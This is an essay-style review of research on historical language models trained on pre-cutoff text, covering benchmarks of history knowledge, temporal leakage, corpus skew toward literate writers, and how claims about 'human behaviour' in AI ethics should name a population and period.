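The Seshat Global History Databank records what scholars know about past societies in a form that computers can process. In *Large Language Models’ Expert-level Global History Knowledge Benchmark (HiST-LLM)*, Hauser, Kondor and colleagues turned 36,000 Seshat entries into multiple-choice questions. The entries cover more than 600 societies, mostly between 4000 BC and AD 1850. Each question asks whether a feature, such as writing, existed in a particular society at a particular time. The possible answers are present, absent, inferred present and inferred absent, where "inferred" means scholars have only indirect evidence.

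The correct answer was "present" for 47 per cent of the questions, so a model that always gave it would get nearly half of them right. To prevent this, Hauser and colleagues calculated the share of correct answers separately for each of the four options and averaged them:

balanced accuracy = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄) / 4.

A model that always answers "present" gets 100 per cent on one option and zero on the others, so it scores 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

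Hauser and colleagues tested seven models in August 2024. The best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 46.0 per cent, and the worst, a small Llama model, scored 33.6 per cent. On a simpler version of the test, with only "present" and "absent" as answers, scores ranged from 57.6 to 63.2 per cent, where guessing would score 50 per cent. On both versions, GPT-4o got about a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score, so telling direct evidence from indirect was not its main problem.

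Most of these models did better on early periods than on recent centuries, even though they were trained mostly on recent text. GPT-4 Turbo scored 55.3 per cent on the period from 8000 to 6000 BC and 38.7 per cent on the period since AD 1500. Hauser and colleagues suggest that models can handle the limited knowledge that exists about early societies but do less well with the complexity of later ones. The early questions may also be easier, because anyone who knows that coins and law courts came later can answer "absent" for a Neolithic village without knowing anything about it.

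The differences between regions were smaller. GPT-4 Turbo did best on Latin America (49.2 per cent) and worst on Oceania (38.0 per cent), with sub-Saharan Africa at 42.6 and Europe at 44.4. The low scores for Oceania and sub-Saharan Africa fit the idea that models are least accurate about places with few writers, but the middling score for Europe does not.

The models fell well short of the answer key, but no historians took the test, so nobody knows how a specialist in Roman law would do on questions about Hawaii. The key relies mostly on sources in English, and experts had reviewed only 14,000 of its 36,000 entries. The models are also two years old, and newer ones may well score higher. But even a perfect score would show only that a model knows which institutions a society had, such as courts and slavery, and not that it could predict what a slave there would have called a fair judgment.

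### Writing like a book from 1913

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked whether a modern model can at least sound like the past. They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. One passage from 1913 ends by introducing the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o continued that cold light "has revolutionized the approach to capturing images", which sounds more like a camera advertisement from 2020 than a book from 1913.

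People are poor at dating short passages, so Underwood and colleagues trained a small model to estimate publication dates. They compared the spread of its estimates for each tested model's passages with the spread for real ones, using a measure that is zero when the two spreads are identical.

| Source of the continuations | Difference from real passages |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, shown one example | 0.310 |
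| GPT-4o, shown 20 examples | 0.350 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples | 0.002 |
| GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 | 0.006 |

Showing GPT-4o more examples did not help. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, produced passages that the judge could hardly tell from real ones. GPT-1914, a small model that Underwood and colleagues trained from scratch, also wrote passages that passed as writing from the period, but they made less sense.

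The automated judge probably relied on coarse features of style, so Underwood and colleagues also used human experts. They chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One passage from 1913 describes a colourful sunrise on the moon, because nobody had yet seen a photograph of a world without an atmosphere. They wrote a question for each passage and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to answer such questions.

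Three experts first judged whether each answer was plausible for a writer in 1914. They accepted 80 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers, 64 per cent of GPT-4o's and 48 per cent of the ordinary GPT-4o mini's. The experts found the task difficult and agreed only moderately. They often had to look up what people knew in 1914, and also had to decide how ethnocentric an answer should be to be plausible for that year.

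A second group of experts saw four answers to each question and tried to pick the one from a real book. They chose the real passage 56 per cent of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30 per cent, GPT-4o's 10 per cent and GPT-4o mini's 4 per cent. The fine-tuned model fooled experts fairly often, but they still picked the real passage much more often than they would have by chance. Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that simulating historical views reliably may require a model trained on period text from the start. They tried only simple prompts on models that are now old, so better prompting of a newer model might close some of the gap.

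*History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, gives a reason to doubt that prompting could close the whole gap. A historian who studies the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot forget the war that followed, and similarly, no prompt can remove what a model has learned from modern text. A model told to answer as if it were 1938 has to withhold that knowledge, which may still affect which dangers it mentions and how confident it sounds.

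### Simulated participants from other centuries

In 2024 the social psychologist Michael Varnum and three colleagues proposed using historical language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, as stand-ins for people of the past in psychology experiments. Varnum explains the idea in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?*. Psychologists who study the past now rely on indirect evidence such as divorce records or the words in old books. They would prefer to have the same kinds of data from Romans, Vikings or medieval Persians that they get from living people, such as survey answers or offers in an economic game.

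Varnum's case for the proposal rests partly on studies of living people. In one study he cites, researchers used ChatGPT to simulate participants in 70 large survey experiments, and its results correlated at about 0.9 with those from real people. He also cites the finding that current models answer most like people in Western and English-speaking countries. He argues that if a model takes on the outlook of the people who wrote its corpus, a different corpus should give it a different outlook.

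That second argument is weaker than it looks, because it is still unclear how much of the Western lean comes from pretraining text rather than post-training. The high correlation also applies to people much like those who wrote the training text. Models did far worse at reproducing how everyday norms differ between present-day societies, even though there is plenty of recent text about those societies.

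Varnum calls the bias in surviving texts "a really vexing challenge" and concedes that a historical model will lean towards elite and educated people. He suggests using what psychologists know about social class today to adjust the model or reweight its answers, and comparing the results with other historical evidence, though he calls these remedies imperfect.

Adjusting for class means assuming that a Roman landowner differed from his slaves in roughly the way that a rich American differs from a poor one. But a psychologist would want to use such a model to find out, among other things, whether class worked the same way in other periods, so the method would assume part of the answer. Comparing the model with other evidence is safer, but this is only possible where such evidence exists, and the model adds less when that evidence is good.

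Psychologists have found differences in sexual preferences between men and women around the world, and Varnum would be more confident that these are part of human nature if they also appeared in societies from hundreds or thousands of years ago. But in many of those societies, men wrote most of the surviving text about what women wanted. A model trained on that text could reproduce the expected differences simply because educated men believed in them.

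### How talkie was made

Several groups have since built historical models large enough to hold a conversation or continue a text. The models in the table differ widely in size. The figures for Ranke-4B come from *A Language Model from 1913*, in which Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe their own model, TypewriterLM.

| Model | Language | Latest text | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
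| talkie | English | 1930 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |
| Ranke-4B (a family of models) | English | 1913 to 1946 | 80 billion tokens | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | English | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.24 billion |
| Lüshi-1840 | Classical Chinese | 1840 | 1.28 billion characters | 983 million |

Göttlich and colleagues, who made Ranke-4B, say models of this kind reproduce the beliefs and uncertainties of a period more reliably than modern ones, though their article gives no measurements. Other recent releases include GPT-1900, two Japanese models, and Mr. Chatterbox, which was trained on Victorian books.

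talkie's training text consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Its developers also trained what they call a modern twin, a model with the same design and the same amount of computing power but with web pages as its training text. A comparison between the two can show what the text itself contributes, which a comparison between talkie and ChatGPT cannot.

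On average, talkie did worse than its twin on standard tests. Many of the questions would have made no sense in 1930, and removing them roughly halved the gap. The two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. *Introducing talkie* attributes the rest of the gap to differences in subject matter and to errors in the scanned text.

Those errors can be severe. In one scan of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "Emerald City" appears as "Emerald Cit4", and stray carets and brackets appear throughout some sentences. In a controlled experiment, talkie's developers trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same computing power, a model trained on conventional scans achieved only 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors,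 but it uses modern language models, which sometimes insert modern facts into the text.

Conventional software works well only on clean pages with simple layouts. Novels and treatises usually have one column of clear type, whereas newspapers have many narrow columns, and letters and diaries are handwritten. Scanning errors are therefore probably less common in books than in the kinds of document in which less educated people were more likely to appear.

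Standard tests can also understate what a historical model has learned, because the questions are in modern English. In one such test, a model chooses the most sensible way to continue a description of an everyday activity. Luo and colleagues had Claude rewrite 2,048 of the questions in an older style, so that "baking cookies", for example, might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 per cent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Because a modern model rewrote the questions, genuine period prose could have a different effect.

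### Teaching a model from 1930 to converse

Ordinary post-training examples are full of modern knowledge and manners, so talkie's developers taught it to converse with questions and answers made from old books. They chose books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. This keeps later facts out, but etiquette manuals describe how people ought to behave, so a model that learns from them may present the ideals of respectable readers as everyone's habits.

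The later stages of talkie's training used modern models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers to a range of requests, and training made talkie more likely to give the kinds of answer that Claude judged better. talkie's ratings for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Another round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. *Introducing talkie* acknowledges that this training inevitably makes the model's behaviour less true to its period, and reports that an earlier version spoke in listicles after training.

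Claude's ratings could also have affected traits that are harder to notice than the format of an answer, such as how often talkie qualifies a claim or how politely it treats a stranger. Talkie's developers hope to use historical models as the judges in future. That would remove one modern influence, but the idea of an assistant that patiently answers any question from anyone is also recent.

Luo and colleagues tried to limit modern influence through vocabulary. They built TypewriterLM's example answers from passages published before 1914 and accepted an answer only if every word *w* in it satisfied

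*w* ∈ *V*(*p*) ∪ *A*,

where *V*(*p*) is the set of words in the source passage *p*, and *A* is a short list of function words such as "the" and "thou". Claude Opus wrote questions to match the first 1,000 answers, and people reviewed them. Luo and colleagues then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for many more answers, and kept 287,860 pairs that another language model judged coherent.

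This rule prevents an answer from using the word "teenager" unless the old passage contains it. Someone could still arrange old words to express a newer idea, since a passage from 1850 may well contain all the words in "a wife should be as free as her husband". A modern model also chose which pairs to keep. Even so, the method leaves much less room for modern prose than letting a modern model write the answers.

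### Later knowledge in earlier models

When someone asked the language model talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin Roosevelt and listed some of his New Deal laws. Its training text was supposed to stop at the end of 1930, two years before his election. The presence of later text or knowledge in such a model is called temporal leakage. The model can also give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany, although its developers used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases. Later text can get in when a catalogue gives a modern document the wrong date, or when an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes.

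Asking about every possible event is impractical, so researchers also measure how surprised a model is by later history. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. They gave each model a description of an event and its year, and calculated how improbable the model found that text:

bits per byte = NLL / (ln 2 × *B*).

NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is a total that grows as the model assigns the words lower probabilities. Dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by *B*, the length of the text in bytes, lets us compare long and short descriptions. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. A modern Llama model showed no such rise after 1913.

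The rise shows that TypewriterLM learned much less about the later period, but an average can hide individual leaks. New words could also cause some of the rise, since the model would predict a description of a computer poorly even if it had somehow read about the event. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under their strict rule, an answer counted as correct only if it gave the right year and an accurate detail that was not in the question.

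| Model | Correct on events before the cutoff | Correct on events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% |

Under a looser rule that ignored the year, the rates for later events were 0.9 per cent for talkie and 0.6 per cent for TypewriterLM. These rates are low partly because the models recall little of anything. A version of TypewriterLM that can answer only one question in 16 about its own period could have been trained on many later documents without being able to reproduce their contents.

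Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later text to the way libraries catalogue series. The catalogue gave the starting year of each series, so every later volume passed the date filter. TypewriterLM had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version had learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, which began in 1789.

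Mistakes like these are easy to recognise, because we know that Czechoslovakia did not exist in 1913. Luo and colleagues warn that later social values may also leak into a model, and that these are much harder to detect. If a model's output condemns corporal punishment, that view may come from a later book in its training text or from someone who opposed the practice at the time. For anyone who wants to use such models to study past attitudes, this is a bigger problem than factual anachronisms.

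Dating is harder still for Chinese, because open collections of classical Chinese text carry no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule assigned work by Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century works but very little from the Qing dynasty (1644–1911). Liu then had a language model date most of the books one by one from their titles and opening lines, and removed paragraphs with signs of later editing. A further check found at least four books too recent for the corpus and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

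Lüshi-1840's surprise, measured relative to a modern model's, was 38 per cent higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. But the rise began well before 1840, because the court chronicles that supply most of the model's Qing text end in 1820. A model's knowledge can therefore end before the date in its name if its sources end earlier.

### An experiment with talkie

People tend to believe that earlier generations were morally better, although surveys over several decades show little change in how people rate the morals of their own time. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tested whether a conversation with talkie would weaken this belief. They randomly assigned 240 people in the United States and Britain to talk with either talkie (121 people) or OpenAI's gpt-5.5 (119 people).

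Participants first rated, from 1 to 7, how much people valued being kind, honest, nice and good today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago. They then talked with their assigned model and tried to predict how it would complete four unfinished sentences, drawn from a set of 12, with a moral verdict and a reason. One of the 12 was about a wife who goes out to work although her husband earns enough for them both. Participants then talked with the model again and repeated the ratings.

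Yakura and colleagues subtracted each person's rating of the past from their rating of the present:

*D* = rating(today) − rating(100 years ago).

A negative *D* means the person believes morals have declined. Someone who rates today 4 and the past 6 has a *D* of −2. If they later lower the past to 5, *D* rises to −1, a change of one point. The average change was 0.87 points among those who talked with talkie and 0.08 among those who talked with gpt-5.5. The difference of 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.44 to 1.15) is a moderate effect. The average belief in decline disappeared among those who talked with talkie.

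Participants' opinion of people today changed little, but those who used talkie lowered their rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66. They reported seeing the past and present differently but were hardly more likely than the other group to say they had reconsidered their own values.

The experiment measures how talkie affects people now, so talkie does not need to represent the people of 1930 accurately. A misleading model could have changed opinions just as much. Yakura and colleagues set four requirements for interpreting such experiments, and their own study meets some more fully than others.

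Historical grounding concerns what text the model's answers draw on and whether other evidence from the period supports them. Eight of the 12 sentences came from old Gallup poll questions, and talkie's verdict matched the majority in the earliest available poll on five of them. Eight questions are too few to show much, and every poll took place after 1930, some decades later. A fairer test may be possible with the version of Ranke-4B whose training text runs to 1946, because Gallup began polling in 1935. Its makers would have to keep newspaper reports of the polls out of that text. Even then, agreement would show only that the model matched the people Gallup reached, and early polls under-represented women and Black southerners.

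Temporal integrity requires that no later knowledge enters any part of the system that participants use. The known leaks in talkie are one problem. Another is that Yakura and colleagues describe the model they used as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as not instruction-tuned in another. If participants talked with the tuned version, they received answers that Claude had helped to shape.

Interaction specification means reporting exactly what participants encountered and how much of it the researchers fixed in advance. Yakura and colleagues prepared one answer from each model for every sentence, choosing from repeated samples. The 12 sentences covered contested subjects such as marriage between races, abortion and the physical punishment of children, and the two models gave opposing answers on ten of them. For example, talkie's answer was that hitting a child who misbehaves is justifiable.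 Participants then rated people of the past on kindness and honesty, so some may have given lower ratings because they objected to talkie's answers about race or women. If the sentences had been about visiting a sick neighbour or returning a lost purse, the effect might have been much smaller.

The control group cannot isolate the effect of the text's date, because gpt-5.5 also differs from talkie in size, style and ability. Participants also knew which kind of model they had, so the label "1930" may itself have affected their ratings. Ratings of people 20 years ago also fell more in the talkie group, although talkie has no information about that period. Yakura and colleagues suggest that participants who lowered their view of 1930 also adjusted their view of the years in between, but some may also have guessed what the study was about.

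talkie's modern twin would have been a better control, as Yakura and colleagues point out, because it shares talkie's design and training budget. A further group could talk with a modern model that claims to be from 1930. If that group changed its mind just as much, the period text would not have been necessary for the effect.

### Earlier cutoffs and fewer kinds of writer

A cutoff reduces temporal skew by removing the recent text that dominates ordinary corpora. But moving the cutoff further back can worsen literacy skew, because a smaller share of people in earlier periods could write, and a smaller share had their writing printed and kept.

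In TypewriterLM's corpus, for example, books from Harvard's library make up 97.7 per cent of the tokens, while Old Bailey trial records, which include testimony from people who could not sign their names, make up 0.07 per cent. Luo and colleagues also dropped books that had scanned badly, and discarded paragraphs of fewer than 100 characters from the rest. That rule removes fragments left by the scanning software, but it would also remove a maid's one-line reply in a novel, which is often a paragraph of its own.

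Giving the court records more weight would help only a little. TypewriterLM's training run covered 140 billion tokens, and the court records contain about 39 million. To fill a tenth of the run, the model would have to read them

0.1 × 140 billion / 39 million ≈ 360 times.

They would make up just over 0.5 per cent if repeated 20 times, which is about the most that helped in the experiments on scarce German text. Luo and colleagues did not test how different mixtures would affect the model.

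The problem is worse for some corpora with early cutoffs than for others. talkie includes newspapers, which quote more kinds of people than treatises do, and developers could also transcribe petitions, letters from paupers and sailors' diaries. The skew also matters less for some purposes. TypewriterLM's corpus is a reasonable source on how educated readers in London or Boston discussed marriage in 1900, because they belonged to the group that wrote and bought books on the subject. Its text comes mainly from the United States and Britain, so it would be a poor guide to readers in Calcutta, even those who wrote in English.

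An early cutoff also removes much of the best evidence about oral societies. Marshall published her account of sharing among the Ju/'hoansi in 1961, and Wiessner began recording their conversations in 1974. A model whose text stops in 1913 has neither source, and its information about the Kalahari comes from travellers, missionaries and colonial officials, few of whom stayed long enough to learn the language. A modern corpus probably contains more reliable information about how a Ju/'hoan camp lived in 1900 than a corpus that ends in 1913, because the observers who made the effort to ask the Ju/'hoansi about their lives came later.

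## What "human behaviour" can mean in AI ethics and design

The last premise of the argument from missing lives is that claims about "human behaviour" need evidence from a wider range of societies than training text covers. Whether they do depends on what the phrase means, and writers on AI use it in at least five senses, often without choosing between them.

| Reading | "Human behaviour" means | Evidence it needs |
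|---|---|---|
| Universal | What people in every society do | Many societies, from many periods |
| Average | What people alive now do on average | A representative sample of the world's population |
| Range | Anything people in any society have done | As many different societies as possible, including vanished ones |
| User | What a system's likely users do | Data on those users |
| Approved | What people may acceptably do | Reasons for a standard, as well as facts about people |

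Comparing a corpus with a reference population can help establish what the average person or the typical user does, but not what is acceptable, because common behaviour can still be wrong.

### Advice about an ageing parent

Suppose a woman asks an assistant what to do about her father, who is 82, lives alone and has begun to forget meals. Its developers designed it to give advice that fits "normal human behaviour".

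A woman might ask an AI assistant how to care for her father. If "human behaviour" means what all humans share, the assistant can tell her that helping one's parents is good, but she already knows that. She wants to know whether he should move in with her, whether to pay a carer, and how much to ask of her brother. Societies differ on all three questions.

The average behaviour of people alive now may suit nobody. If half the world's families took in a father who needed care and the other half arranged paid care for him, the average would describe neither group. The full range of human behaviour is even less useful as advice, because it includes nomadic foragers who left behind people too weak to travel. But knowing that range could stop an AI assistant from calling a care home unnatural or a shared household old-fashioned.

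Data on likely users are more useful, because the answer depends on local facts. In India and Singapore, parents who cannot support themselves can legally claim maintenance from their adult children, while adult children in England have no such duty. But the user is the daughter, and the advice will affect her father at least as much as her. If he has never used a chatbot, an assistant fitted to its users' behaviour will reflect her generation's view of what old people need.

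A standard of acceptable conduct protects him to some extent. Even if most children in his town took over a parent's pension without asking, the assistant should not suggest it. A sensible assistant would ask where he lives, what he wants and who could help, and would rule out some common behaviour whatever the answers. To do this, it needs to know about people who never write to it, though it needs little knowledge of prehistory.

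### Calling a model "human-like"

Researchers also use the phrase to describe what a model does. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that models "often generate human-like responses in moral scenarios". It also mentions research that found too little variance in models' answers. Both findings can be true, because a model can match the average of people's answers without matching their spread. Suppose half the people in a survey rate an act 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5. A model that always answers 3 matches the average, though nobody in the survey gave that answer.

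If "human-like" is read as a claim about every society, answers from a few countries cannot support it. The claim might also be uninformative, because a model could approve of returning favours, as people nearly everywhere do, and still weigh favours against other duties in a way that no actual people would.

"Human-like" can also be praise for an assistant that seems warm and patient. People often aren't warm or patient, so training a model to be warmer may bring it closer to an ideal than to any population. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports training models "to behave in a human-like manner" and warns that such behaviour may lead users to trust the models too much. It also says that the models' performance on "general human-like behaviors" remains unclear. Testing that would first require deciding whose behaviour counts as general.

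*Centaur* (2024), by Binz and colleagues, makes the bolder claim that its model "robustly captures human behavior". They further trained a Llama model on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. On data held back from training, the model outperformed specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

Binz and colleagues also checked that their model fails to predict non-human behaviour. In one experiment, it predicted 64 per cent of people's responses but only 35 per cent of artificial ones. This is good evidence that it learned something specific to people. But the comparison was with artificial responses, so it does not show whether the model captures people in general or only the kinds of people who take part in psychology experiments.

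*Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment on Centaur, argues that predicting behaviour does not amount to a theory of cognition. It adds that Binz and colleagues first presented Centaur as a unified model of human cognition, then softened that claim in the final paper. Narrowing "cognition" to "behaviour" answers part of the criticism but does not specify whose behaviour the model predicts.

This matters most when researchers use models in place of human participants. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises social scientists who do so without reflection, and points out that using a model this way means assuming it has some human-like qualities. A model that resembles American students has such qualities, but not the ones needed to learn about Kenyan farmers.

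### A developer in 1913

Suppose a developer in 1913 had modern computers and used the text then available to define human behaviour. Her corpus might resemble TypewriterLM's, which consists almost entirely of library books. We can now see many errors in such a definition, some of which she and the writers she relied on could have found at the time.

She could have found out who was missing. About four in five of the world's adults could not read in 1900, and census reports gave literacy rates for many countries. If she had compared those figures with her list of authors, she would have seen that the definition described people who wrote books.

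Other errors were already in dispute. Many of her books would have claimed that some races were born less intelligent than others. The anthropologist Franz Boas had argued against this in *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911), so her corpus could have contained the correction. But a definition based on how often writers made a claim would have given his view little weight. She would have had to examine his arguments to detect the error.

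Comparing languages would have helped as well. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, when Poland regained independence. Writers who lived under foreign empires probably wrote differently about obeying the state than writers in London did. If she had found different ideas of normal obedience in the two corpora, she would have had reason to doubt that either described everyone.

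She could also have noticed that nobody had recorded at length how the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari explained their own customs, and she could have paid someone to do so.

Some errors were unavoidable. No one in 1913 could have observed how people live with television, antibiotics or reliable contraception. Talkie, the model trained on text that stops at the end of 1930, has a similar limit. When it was asked about a second world war, its output described one as unlikely and included the line "The madness of 1914-1918 has passed away," according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. The output also included a warning about "smouldering animosities" in Europe. The training text contained reasons for both hope and worry, but no text from 1930 could have shown which was justified.

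A developer who defines human behaviour from today's text can make the same checks that were possible in 1913. She can count the missing writers, look for minority arguments, compare languages and fund fieldwork while the people concerned are still alive. She knows how badly a definition from 1913 would have aged, but she cannot tell which of today's generalisations will fail, so she should at least put a date on her definition. Adding older text will not help with behaviour that nobody has yet had the chance to show. For example, people have been talking to ChatGPT for less than four years, so any claim about how humans treat conversational machines is based on very brief experience.

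### How much of humanity a claim should cover

One proposal is that anyone making a claim about human behaviour should name the population and the period. This usually takes one sentence and lets other people test the claim. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which describes a tool for trying out behavioural experiments on simulated participants, gives examples of what can go wrong. In one case the model worked from an obsolete norm, in another it reasoned about a nearby population, and in a third it missed the institutional context. Demographic labels did not reveal any of these errors.

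Those cases support naming the period as well as the people, so that readers know what to check. They also show that a label does not make a description accurate, since a researcher can ask for "Kenyan farmers in 2026" and get a description that fits their parents' generation.

Neuman and Coleman (2026), in *The Third Ambition*, want social scientists to use language models to study people. They call a model a "condensate" of human symbolic behaviour, meaning a compressed record of how people argue, explain and justify themselves in text. They describe this record as a historically contingent sample that favours literate people who are online. Yet one question they would use it to study is "How do humans reason about fairness versus loyalty?" The word "symbolic" rightly excludes most of what people do, but "humans" is still too broad for such a sample.

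A prompt cannot fully correct for an unrepresentative sample. If a researcher tells a model to draw only on its Hindi training text, its answers will change. But pretraining mixes all the text together, so the model cannot use the Hindi text separately, and any inference from its answers to Hindi speakers is indirect.

People who build practical tools have a good argument for using a narrower sample. Someone filing a tax return in 2026 needs this year's rules, and a medical assistant that weighted every century equally would give a lot of bad medical advice. Users of these tools need present-day text, and correcting the temporal skew would make the tools worse.

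This argument justifies using recent evidence, but not necessarily recent text. About 2 billion people are offline, and many others never write in public. A health service for farmers who cannot read would serve people alive today, but today's web pages might describe those farmers badly. The argument is therefore a much better defence of over-representing recent societies than of over-representing literate ones.

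Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, raise a different objection to relying on the present. An assistant that learns today's values and repeats them to millions of people may reinforce them, including any that are mistaken. They call this value lock-in, and fear that it could slow the kind of moral change that ended slavery. If they are right, an assistant that suits each of its users can still do harm by making their opinions harder to change.

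Another view is that AI ethics needs only the moral rules that people share. Nearly every society in the ethnographic record approves of helping kin, returning favours and dividing resources fairly. Developers who built on these rules could avoid imposing one region's customs on another, and would start from principles that most users already accept.

People who follow these rules can still face conflicting obligations. The woman with the forgetful father may have to choose between paying for his care and paying for her son's schooling, and both are ways of helping kin. Agreement also doesn't make a rule right. People in every known society favour their own relatives, but we call a judge who does so corrupt. Shared rules are a reasonable starting point for discussing ethics, but they leave most of the hard cases undecided.

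A more cautious position is that the past should inform descriptions of people without setting standards for them. Writers in many slave-owning societies treated slavery as normal. A model would misdescribe those societies without this information, but it would be dangerous if training led it to endorse slavery. We can use the full range of what people have done to help judge what is possible without copying any of it.

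But calling some older norms worse assumes a standard, and if that standard is only what most people now accept, it also belongs to a particular time. Some older norms may also have been better. Ju/'hoan camps mocked people who acted like big shots, and a reader today might decide that this was wise. The position is stronger if present norms are held to the same test, so that every norm needs a reason and its age counts neither for nor against it.

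### Human rights and less WEIRD models

Many people would look to human rights for those reasons. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, used them to test whether making models less WEIRD has a cost. They had five models answer questions from the World Values Survey, then ranked countries by how closely their people's answers matched each model's. They compared that ranking with rankings of the countries by each of the five WEIRD traits, using a correlation that, when there are no ties, is

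τ = (*P* − *Q*) / (*P* + *Q*).

*P* is the number of pairs of countries that are in the same order in both rankings, and *Q* is the number in opposite orders. A high score means the model's answers are closest to those of the most Western, educated, industrialised, rich or democratic countries.

Three language models then judged whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or any of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges classified it as one. In the table, the WEIRD score is the average of each model's five correlations, and the other columns show the percentage of answers that violated each document.

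| Model | WEIRD score | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, such as BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to violate human rights. That range matches the percentage-point gap between these models and GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration. Compared with GPT-3.5, which narrowly has the highest WEIRD score, Qwen's violation rate was only 0.1 points higher and BLOOM's was 1.7 points higher.

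The five models form ten pairs, and in eight of them the less WEIRD model had more violations under the Universal Declaration. If WEIRDness had no connection with violations, a pattern at least that strong would occur about one time in nine. The count was five of ten under both the Arab and African charters, and four under the ASEAN declaration. The evidence for a general trend is therefore weak, and all five models are now old.

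The measure of violations also has problems. Some of the answers are plainly objectionable. Llama-3 and BLOOM agreed that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, and GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is. But GPT-4 and BLOOM also answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights, even though someone who says that may be complaining about the practice.

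Zhou and colleagues checked 150 answers by hand and found that the three judge models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) were right about 91 per cent of the time. But only about 14 per cent of answers counted as violations, so a judge that never reported one would be right about 86 per cent of the time. The three judges were also among the five models being tested.

The survey's results are a better argument against simple calls for less WEIRD models than the comparison is. Asked whether a man is justified in beating his wife, 91 per cent of New Zealanders answered "never", compared with 23 per cent of people in Tajikistan. A developer who aimed only to match each country's answers would have to reproduce that difference, including in conversations with Tajik women who ask for help.

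Supporters of less WEIRD models can reply that human rights documents have the same skew as training text, because they are recent and written. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, when most of Africa was under colonial rule, and ASEAN adopted its own declaration in 2012. Highly educated people drafted all of these documents. The American Anthropological Association warned in 1947 that a universal declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. If the Universal Declaration does so, a model trained on Western text would naturally produce answers that agree with it.

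This reply limits what the percentages mean. They measure distance from a modern legal standard, not how well people without written laws treated one another. But the origin of a standard does not show that it is wrong, and people from outside the West also shaped this one. Hansa Mehta, an Indian delegate, is known for changing "all men" to "all human beings" in the first article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A woman whose husband beats her also has a reason to object, whether or not anyone in her society has written that reason down. If researchers hear only from her husband and the village elders, their record of local values may leave her out too.

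### Nine centuries of moral change

*ProgressGym* uses old text to study how moral standards change. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two Llama 3 models further on each century's share, which gave them 18 models to stand in for people of the past. They took 1,868 questions from existing tests of moral beliefs and worldviews, then expanded these to 5,104 by varying the form of the questions and adding scenarios that a language model had generated. They summarised each historical model's answers as a list of 19 numbers, for traits such as loyalty to one's group. They compared two lists, *u* and *v*, by calculating

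similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|),

which equals 1 when the numbers in both lists are in the same proportions.

Qiu and colleagues then set three tests for methods of training an assistant. In the first, the assistant has to keep up with values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to anticipate later values. In the third, the assistant's answers also influence the simulated people, and the test measures whether that influence helps or delays moral change.

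One method extends recent trends. If *x*(*n*) is how strongly people in century *n* prefer one answer to another, the simplest forecast for the next century is

*x*(*n* + 1) = 2*x*(*n*) − *x*(*n* − 1).

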